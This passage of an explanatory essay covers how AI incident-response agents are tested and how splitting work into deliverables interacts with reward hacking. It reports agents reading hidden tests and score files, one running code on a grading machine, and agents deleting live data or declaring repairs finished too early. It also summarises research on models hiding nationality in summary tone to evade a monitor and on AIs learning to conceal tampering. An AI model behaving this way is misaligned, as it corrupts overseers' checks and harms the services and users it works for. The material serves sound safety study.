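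| Codex | A coding agent works step by step | 8.1, 20.4 | 132%, 86% |

Keep-agent had the highest score although its model never used a tool. In each round, ordinary code collected the data, the model returned a diagnosis and possibly a repair for each incident, and ordinary code carried out the plan. This is a renewed plan with a two-minute interval. With Kimi, Keep-agent cost $0.72 a run, while ReAct, which let the model choose every step, cost $4.02. The runbook, a simple finished controller, scored higher than everything except Keep-agent with Kimi.

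Much of Keep-agent's advantage came from its rules for grouping alerts. RAG used the same kind of model call, the same data and the same plan format, but left the grouping to the model. It scored 18 points lower with Kimi and 23 points lower with Luna. A team that has to split this job may gain more from writing good grouping rules than from giving the AI more freedom to act.

However, these scores mostly reflect diagnosis, which is itself a deliverable. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of faults in time. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, and it did so for one of 57 faults in one application with Kimi and two of 59 with Luna. Repairs therefore contributed less than one point to its score of 41.3.

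The agents often acted on the right service but chose the wrong remedy. Of the 46 actions ReAct took with Kimi, 44 were on services whose faults it never repaired. Delay made this worse. In one run, Claude Code identified the service that had received a faulty version, but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It went back to the earlier version in minute 52, but the program removed the fault in minute 54, before the repair could take effect. Keep-agent handled the same type of fault in another application by going back to the earlier version three minutes after the fault began.

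Some agents did more harm than good. RAG with Kimi left users with 51 per cent more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted. Doing nothing is harder to beat in SRE-Marathon than in most real outages, because SRE-Marathon's faults disappear by themselves after a few minutes. It is a fairly good policy for any system whose deviations fade quickly. In a real service, a faulty setting usually stays until someone changes it, so doing nothing does far more harm.

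Agents might do better in practice than these results suggest, for other reasons to do with the test's design. Tian and colleagues chose cheap models, kept each run under $8, and deliberately made faults arrive much faster than in a typical hour of real operation. A diagnosis had to match the recorded component exactly, so an agent could name the right cause in different words and get no credit.

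They also ran ReAct under lighter loads, with each fault left in place until the end of the run. It repaired 50 per cent of faults when there were five, 18 per cent when there were ten and 0.6 per cent in the full test. The lighter runs differed from the full test in several other ways, including the interval between rounds, so they don't show how much of the drop came from overlapping faults. ReAct's ability to group alerts fell much less, from 80 per cent to 73 and then 69, which suggests that load affects repair much more than diagnosis.

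### Recovering from a wrong diagnosis

Agents do much better when they face one incident at a time. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live applications. Each problem is a separate episode, usually with one fault but sometimes several. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and then try to repair the system. The agents diagnosed 38 to 73 per cent of the problems correctly and mitigated 40 to 79 per cent.

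Stratus, an agent that can undo a failed repair and try again, had the highest mitigation rate, at 78.5 per cent, but its diagnosis was right only 61.5 per cent of the time. It mitigated 89 per cent of the problems it diagnosed correctly and 62 per cent of those it diagnosed incorrectly, so about 30 per cent of its successes began with a wrong diagnosis.

After a wrong diagnosis, agents can still succeed in two ways. Sometimes they recognise a symptom and apply a remedy that works even though they misunderstood the cause. At other times they see that the problem persists, form a new theory and try again. Stratus made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. If an engineer had asked for only one diagnosis and one fix, many of these recoveries would probably have been lost. Clark and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, so the size of the loss is unknown.

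Some problems require understanding feedback within the service itself. In one, a program repeated its request up to 30 times if it got no answer within 50 milliseconds. A brief shortage of computing power made requests time out, and the repeats added load that made more requests time out. Each repeat was a sensible response to a lost request, but together they kept the service overloaded after the shortage ended. In problems of this kind, no agent identified both the aggressive repeats and the shortage that set them off.

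### Knowing when a repair is finished

Of these tests, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used the strongest models. It gave ten models 20 repair tasks on live applications, with one hour for each attempt. When the agent declared it had finished, the test sent more traffic through the service for three minutes and measured errors and delays. It also checked that the repair would survive a restart or a return of the original trigger, and that the agent hadn't changed anything outside the task. An attempt passed only if it met all these conditions.

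The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3 per cent of attempts. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent. For eight models, going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the average pass rate only from 39 to 44 per cent and more than doubled the cost.

Agents took their first correct action quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55 per cent of attempts, they carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59 per cent of those attempts passed and the other 672 failed.

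About half of those 672 failures came from agents stopping too soon. For example, an agent might correct a setting and declare success while delayed orders were still queued or duplicate records from the outage remained in the database. Most of these services didn't recover during the three minutes of measurement, so waiting longer wouldn't have been enough without someone cleaning up the damage.

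In most of the remaining failures, the agent spoiled a good repair or broke a safety condition. In 38 attempts, it fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it too far. Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those that kept making changes. This doesn't prove that the extra changes caused the failures, since an agent that sees continuing errors has more reason to keep working. But within nearly every task with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes of the last correct action did better than those that took five minutes or more.

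These results suggest that the work could be split between the AI and an ordinary program. The AI could deliver a repair and then leave the service alone while the program runs the checks. If errors stay high or a restart undoes the repair, the program could send the AI the new measurements and request another deliverable. A backlog that needs clearing would then show up in the measurements even if the AI had judged the job done. Each round would add a few minutes, which matters less once the first action has restored most of the service.

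Someone has to write those checks, and they need to cover more than whether the service works. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9 per cent of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9 per cent of those on cleaning up afterwards. All the clean-up checks came from two tasks, so the last figure may not apply widely.

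One of those tasks reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre. After staff rebuilt a server, its new digital key didn't match the one in a central registry, and users couldn't get their data. Some agents saw the status "approved" and didn't check the key behind it. Others corrected the mismatch but made a neighbouring server unreachable. The better agents restored access to the data but nearly always left the incident marked as open, so an engineer on the next shift could waste time on an outage that had already ended.

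Tests of this kind seldom include people, so it is hard to know how far agents fall behind them. In DBA-Bench, an exception cited by Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of cases, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated method.

### When looking does the damage

InfraBench also documents agents doing damage during diagnosis, a part of the work that sounds harmless. In one task, an agent had to recover a damaged SQLite database. SQLite, a common database program, can keep recent changes in a separate file called a write-ahead log and copy them into the main file later. An engineer would first copy both files. Some agents opened the database straight away to see what was wrong, which can make SQLite process the log and discard the evidence needed for the recovery. Gao and colleagues found this kind of destructive diagnosis in at least one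 attempt by 13 of the 18 combinations they tested.

An AI asked only for a diagnosis can still harm a service if it investigates on the live system, because some of the queries it runs can also change that system. An engineer can avoid this by giving the AI a copy of the data or read-only tools. Google's system for adding information to alerts, for example, has read-only access.

Other agents took destructive shortcuts. After a network fault, some deleted live data from one copy of a distributed database, or wiped a machine to force it to rejoin the group. Gao and colleagues' review flagged only 27 of 16,511 recorded commands as risky, though the records were incomplete. Most of the 27 were attempts to find or inspect the hidden tests. One agent ran the grading script and read the files containing its scores. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, an agent gained the ability to run its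 own code on the grading machine. A comparable failure in a real service would be an agent silencing an alert by changing the monitoring software, which is a good reason to keep the checks where the agent can't reach them.

### A scheduling rule for Google's clusters

Running a service involves assigning computing jobs to machines as well as responding to incidents. In the same data centers where AI has controlled the cooling, a program called Borg continually decides which machine should run each new job. It makes these decisions too quickly and too often for a person to approve them, but an AI has improved them by delivering a short piece of code.

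The difficulty is that a machine can run out of memory while its processors still have plenty of capacity, or the other way round. The spare capacity is then useless. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and automatic tests select the best, produced this rule for scoring a machine:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the processor capacity that the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score.

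Suppose a job needs two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with four processors and 8 gigabytes free has ratios of 0.5 and 0.5, and scores −3. A machine with four processors and 40 gigabytes free has ratios of 0.5 and 0.1, and scores −5.8. The rule assigns the job to the first machine, which will have two processors and 4 gigabytes left for another job like it. On the second machine, the job would take half the processors and leave 36 gigabytes of memory that later jobs might not be able to use.

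AlphaEvolve developed a scheduling rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and Google tested the rule on more recent workloads before putting it into use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reports that people can read the rule's code, predict what it will do and find faults in it.

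This work was unusually easy to split. Google had good records of past jobs and could quickly simulate how a new rule would have handled them. A poor rule would waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg rules those machines out first. Outage response lacks this protection, since the cause may be one nobody has seen before and the wrong action can make the outage worse.

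Like most of the cooling results, the 0.7 per cent is a gain over a rule that already used feedback. Google hasn't published a comparison with an AI that kept redesigning the rule as workloads changed. The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), gives no newer figure for scheduling but describes other finished rules, including one that made Google's Spanner database write 20 per cent less extra data.

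A finished rule can also use more feedback than this one. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a scheduling system that predicts how long each virtual machine, a rented share of a physical computer, will keep running. The few that run for more than 30 days use 18 per cent of the resources, so a wrong prediction about one of them can be wasteful. The system therefore keeps updating its predictions while the machines run, and corrects many errors without a new program.

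Google measured the gain from AlphaEvolve's rule across its clusters after deployment, but neither AlphaEvolve announcement says who monitors the rule now. A change in the mix of jobs could make it less effective without triggering an alert, because jobs would still run and only wasted capacity would rise. Google could detect this by running the previous rule on a small random sample of clusters and comparing the waste. If the difference disappeared, engineers could give AlphaEvolve the recent workloads and request a new rule.

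## Checking whether the split removes goals about the world

The purpose of splitting a job is to get the work from an AI that aims only at a good output. A split can keep most of the value of feedback and still fail at this, because an AI that hands over files may choose them for their effects on the world. Whether it does depends on who carries out the action, what the AI remembers between deliverables, what its training rewarded, and which measure the whole arrangement keeps improving from round to round.

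| | Thermostat | Renewed heating plan | Language-model agent running the heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the action | The thermostat | The thermostat, following the AI's schedule | The agent |
| What it remembers | The setpoint | Whatever the family puts in the morning file | Its notes and a record of its earlier actions |
| What training rewarded | It had no training | Either schedules that look good or schedules that led to low bills | Usually success at tasks, often judged by results |
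| What the whole arrangement optimises | Closeness to the setpoint | Whatever the family reports back each morning | Its measure of success, by any route its tools allow |

The danger in a feedback loop comes from including something that can search widely for ways to improve a later measurement. A thermostat closes a loop with the house every minute, but it is harmless because it can't search this way. If a lamp warms its sensor, the thermostat lets the house go cold, but it could never discover that warming the sensor is a way to get the right reading.

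The renewed plan needs more watching, although it looks safer because the AI never touches the heating. Suppose the family rates its comfort at eight each evening and includes the rating in the next morning's file. Over a month, the schedules could drift towards cold afternoons and a burst of heat at seven. Each schedule looks reasonable and differs only slightly from the last, but together they steer the house towards good ratings instead of comfort. The family can't forbid all steering, because plans made without the readings would be no better than a fixed plan, so it has to find out what the plans are steering the house towards.

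The language-model agent has more ways to act. If its tools include email and the energy account, it could lower the bill by switching tariffs or by persuading the family to keep the house at 17 degrees.

Who carries out the action is the easiest of these things to check, but the least informative. A person or a simple program between the AI and the equipment can block fast or irreversible steps, which is one reason Google makes its incident agent send requests through a separate control program. But if the family enters every setting the AI recommends, the AI controls the house as closely as if it entered the settings itself.

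### What the AI remembers

An AI that starts each deliverable with no memory of earlier work can't continue an earlier scheme unless someone gives it a record of that work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how language models act when given such a record. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, a model saw a list of earlier actions and the feedback on them, and then received a new request.

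In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the kind of action that had scored well before, even though it now harmed the user or the business. In one case the user had been shot, and the model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the record, no model behaved this way. *ANCHOR* (2026) attributes the problem to agents using whatever accompanied past success as a shortcut.

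Shao and colleagues wrote the records themselves, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also ran a less artificial test, in which a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse, so a family that checked its AI for only the first 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

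Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate of harmful choices only from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Removing the scores from the record may work better. For example, a renewed heating plan needs yesterday's temperatures to correct its errors, but the record can omit the family's rating of "excellent".

### How rewarding results can teach tampering

Training matters more than memory, because it shapes what the AI tries to do with what it remembers. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argued against the idea of an AI outwitting humanity at "3-dimensional chess". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with them that AI's advantage will probably lie in short, well-defined decisions, and that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could postpone the most serious problems. But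 he thought training for short tasks could still produce AIs with long-term aims.

Christiano's example is an AI that writes code for a business. The business can judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices, or it can run the code, monitor the servers and see what users say in the first hour. Judging the code without running it handicaps the AI, because running an engineer's code is an extremely useful way to evaluate it. Running it becomes more important as the engineer gets better and the employer becomes less able to follow the engineer's decisions. Competition of the kind Gwern describes would also push businesses to run the code.

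Rewarding results selects for good code, but also for code that makes the results look good. An AI could hide errors, alter logs, delete complaints or manipulate users. The cooling controller that exploited two mismatched thermometers is a mild example. Christiano doesn't worry much about small cases like this. He worries about how businesses would respond if they became common:

1. The business rewards code for its results in the first hour.
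2. Some versions of the AI earn high rewards by faking those results.
3. Weeks later, the business finds out, perhaps because customers complain by phone or never come back.
4. It adds these incidents to the training data as examples of what to avoid.
5. The AI learns either not to tamper, or not to tamper in any way that the business would later catch.

An AI that has learned only to escape detection must consider what the business will discover weeks later, even though the business wanted only an hour's work. If the business discovers something even later and corrects the AI again, the AI could learn to consider events further in the future.

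Long-term aims could also become more common without anyone training on the incidents. Christiano imagines that 95 per cent of AI systems have short-term aims and tamper whenever they can, while 5 per cent have long-term aims and behave well for now. If there are 100 systems and each audit removes half of the remaining tamperers, about three tamperers are left after five audits. The five systems with long-term aims then make up more than 60 per cent of the total.

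That result depends on having no honest versions at the start. If 50 of the 100 had been honest, 45 had tampered and five had been patient, honest versions would make up almost 90 per cent of those left after the same audits. Because these audits can't distinguish an honest version from a patient one, the argument depends on how often training produces honesty.

A participant in the discussion objected that Christiano's scenario requires businesses to ignore the problem he describes. The participant argued that even a superhuman AI would find it hard to hide nearly all tampering, and that some of the damage would reach the employer. On this view, a dishonest AI is more like a dishonest employee or careless accounting, which businesses spend money to avoid, than like climate change. Climate change is hard to address because most of the harm falls on people other than the emitters.

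Another participant replied that the cheapest remedy is to train until the visible misbehaviour stops, which can happen because the AI has only learned to hide it. Each business would then have solved its immediate problem, and the risk from AIs that merely seem honest would fall on everyone. Christiano agreed that tampering would hurt profits but didn't think this would lead to a real fix, because developers can quickly train a competent model out of any problem common enough to notice. He put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at 40 per cent if training methods stayed roughly the same, and called the figure a wild guess. He also thought researchers could most likely measure whether models avoid all tampering or only tampering that can be detected.

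The objection is convincing when an employer eventually sees the damage, but much weaker when a business sees the damage stop and doesn't know why. A business can avoid some of this risk by never rewarding the AI for results, if it can accept the disadvantage.

### MONA: rewarding the plan instead of the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to do that at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose the action that maximises

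reward now + expected rewards later.

With MONA, it learns to maximise

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is a judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the job. The overseer has to make this judgement by thinking ahead, without looking at what happened. The AI can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward for behaviour its designers wouldn't want, through at least two steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA-trained AI has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

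The MONA paper compares the method with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and the program earned reward for passing the tests. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and the program would pass eight of the ten thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. The total reward is then 0.9 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training counts the program's reward towards the tests, so it favours trivial ones. With MONA, the tests earn 0.1 either way.

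After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the problems, the MONA-trained model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

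In the second environment, the model summarised a made-up loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues biased the answers so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model scored 1 point for each decision that matched the "correct" one and −1 for each that didn't, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

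The ordinarily trained model beat that limit. It wrote more negative summaries for applicants of some nationalities, then used the tone of those summaries when it made the decision. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never flagged this. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

*MONA three month later*, an update by the same team, reports that the model also hid nationality in a run where the team had accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning it openly earned extra reward. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so hiding it was easier to learn. This makes the hidden coding more worrying, because an AI's written explanation can show no sign of a problem even if nobody trained the AI to avoid a monitor.

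The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both in and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the job as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. MONA also ended the cheating in an agent that had started out always cheating.

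### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons no overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still do better than its overseer, and with accurate approval it does at least as well as an expert whose judgement it learns from. But Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm and better monitoring would be enough.

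MONA also cannot stop an AI from cheating within a single step, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers. The steps must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge. In a split job, each deliverable is a step. An engineer can judge a day's heating schedule in a few minutes, but not a large neural network that will run the heating for a year.

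The overseer also has to avoid basing approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried giving each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and using the success of the copy's decision as the approval. The AI went back to cheating by writing nationality into the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues expect less protection the more approval depends on outcomes, until at the extreme MONA is just ordinary reinforcement learning. An engineer who waits for Friday's gas bill before grading Monday's schedule is at that extreme.

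Approval based on a simulator still rewards the AI for results, but it doesn't reward exploiting anything in the real plant that the simulator leaves out. The controller at Yokkaichi learned this way, so the main reassurance there is that it can do little with two valves and fixed limits.

MONA limits what the AI is rewarded for, but it doesn't limit what the AI can see. An AI trained this way can still read fresh temperatures every morning, so the family keeps most of the benefit of a renewed plan. But the AI can no longer learn from experience which schedules work, and that learning helped a lot in some of the cooling trials.

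The evidence is still narrow. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an environment where agents bid against each other in auctions, but they couldn't test MONA properly there because even the ordinarily trained agents never settled into collusion. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the box game with one that had learned from examples. The best run had no cheating, but the agent did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained the agent for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so these results don't yet show that a realistic overseer keeps MONA safe.

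According to *MONA three month later*, most chatbot training from human ratings already resembles MONA, because people rate one response at a time. Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval, but that short-sighted training is likely to leave much less room for cheating.

### What the whole arrangement optimises

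Even if every part of an arrangement is short-sighted, the way people choose among the parts may not be. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

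Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, so an agent that maximizes only its current-round score should defect. Agents trained only on the current round almost always did. But an agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

Krueger and colleagues then trained many such agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the agents now cooperated, giving up reward in the current round to improve the next one. Each agent was still learning to maximise the same thing as before, but those that happened to cooperate scored better when the replacements were made, so they were copied.

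A company that deploys an AI can create the same kind of selection without training anything. Suppose a heating company offers ten versions of its planning AI, all trained to write schedules that look good on paper, and every quarter drops the versions whose customers had the highest bills. The company is then selecting for lower bills, which are an effect on the world. That may be what it wants, but it can no longer claim that nothing in the arrangement is aimed at such effects.

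One remedy is to rotate the agents among copies of the environment, so that any benefit from an agent's investment goes to the next agent. This largely worked in the simple game. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where selection had made the recommendation programs more accurate but had also made them change readers' interests faster. A standard learning method also failed the game without selection, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation and defection mostly followed defection, which made cooperation look better than it was for the current round. Setting an AI's horizon to one step doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, so someone has to test how the AI behaves.

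Steering can arise without training or selection during the job, because outputs change the world and return as inputs. Alexander Pan and colleagues named this in-context reward hacking in 2024. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, recount the original finding that GPT-4 made tweets more toxic when it rewrote them to get more engagement. They then repeated the experiment with four models, each of which wrote a tweet, received feedback on it and wrote another. Toxicity rose over the rounds in 55 per cent of runs with GPT-3.5, 69 per cent with Qwen2.5, 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 85 per cent with Llama 3.1.

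Random drift alone would have raised toxicity in about half of the runs, so the effect is small for GPT-3.5 and large for Llama. Engagement was scored by a language model rather than real readers, and all four models are old by late 2026. The result still matters for splitting because the AI only delivered text, with fixed parameters and no access to a Twitter account. An online shop creates the same loop when it gives an AI last week's click rates and asks for a better headline.

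Wan and colleagues also gave the models tasks, such as deleting files or moving money, to carry out with simulated tools. The models acted unsafely in 22 to 33 per cent of tasks. When up to two tool errors could occur per task instead of none, GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe actions rose from 10 to 32 per cent, perhaps because it looked for ways round the errors. GPT-4's rate didn't rise.

Their remedy has the model list three to five safety constraints before it starts, then generate several candidates and pick one that is both safe and useful. For GPT-4, the share of runs with rising toxicity fell from 76 to 37 per cent, and unsafe tool use fell from 22 to 7 per cent. This helps with harms the model can think of beforehand, but it might not think to list the family's cold afternoons.

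### Carlsmith's case for short-horizon systems

Carlsmith's *How much useful, alignment-relevant cognitive work can be done using AIs* argues that an AI with only short-term aims can often do long-term work. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes a plan, then new steps as events unfold. At each step, it cares only about the reward for that proposal. If the person can recognise a good next step, the AI's best way to earn the reward is to propose steps that really do lead to the money.

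This is closed-loop work done through deliverables. Like MONA, it depends on someone being able to judge each step without waiting for the result. Carlsmith thinks much AI safety research meets this condition, including finding bugs in code, running short experiments and writing papers for review. The butadiene column at Yokkaichi meets it less well, because operators couldn't judge the AI's individual valve movements.

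Carlsmith accepts four reasons for doubt. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check. Developers may not have enough control over an AI's aims to keep them short-term. Someone could easily turn a powerful short-term planner into a dangerous long-term one, for example by running it in a loop with a distant goal. And businesses that train AIs directly for long-term results may outcompete those that don't.

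If the AI really does have short-term aims, the first doubt is less serious. An AI that cares only about approval and can fool its overseer will produce plans that look good and don't work. Those plans could be expensive, but the AI has no reason to make them serve a takeover. The second doubt is more serious because an AI with hidden long-term aims might also write excellent next steps for as long as that suited it, and inspecting the steps would not reveal the difference. Evidence about the AI's aims has to come from how it was trained and from tests that give it a chance to misbehave.

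### A checklist for a split job

A family or plant that buys a general-purpose AI can't see most of its training. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers increasingly train language models with multi-step reinforcement learning. Buyers should therefore assume that the training check below fails unless the developer can show otherwise, and rely more on the other checks.

| What should be true | How to check | Sign that it has failed |
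|---|---|---|
| Only a named person or program can change the controlled system | Match every change in the equipment log to an approved deliverable | A change has no deliverable behind it |
| The approver can recognise a bad deliverable | Occasionally slip in one with a known fault | The approver accepts it |
| The AI remembers only what is in the file | Give the same file to a fresh copy of the AI | The original's answer uses facts that aren't in the file |
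| Past scores don't drive the advice | Remove old ratings from the file and ask again | The AI stops recommending what used to score well |
| Training rewarded the deliverable, not what followed | Ask the developer what determined the rewards and when | Rewards used later results, or the AI excels on the trained measure and does badly on an independent one |
| Nobody selects versions only by their results | Write down why each version replaced the last | Scores improve from version to version, but reviewers who can't see the results find the plans no better |
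| Repeated outputs have no unwanted side effects | Track measures that nobody rewards, and withhold results from the AI in a comparison group | Toxicity, complaints or cold afternoons increase only where results return to the AI |
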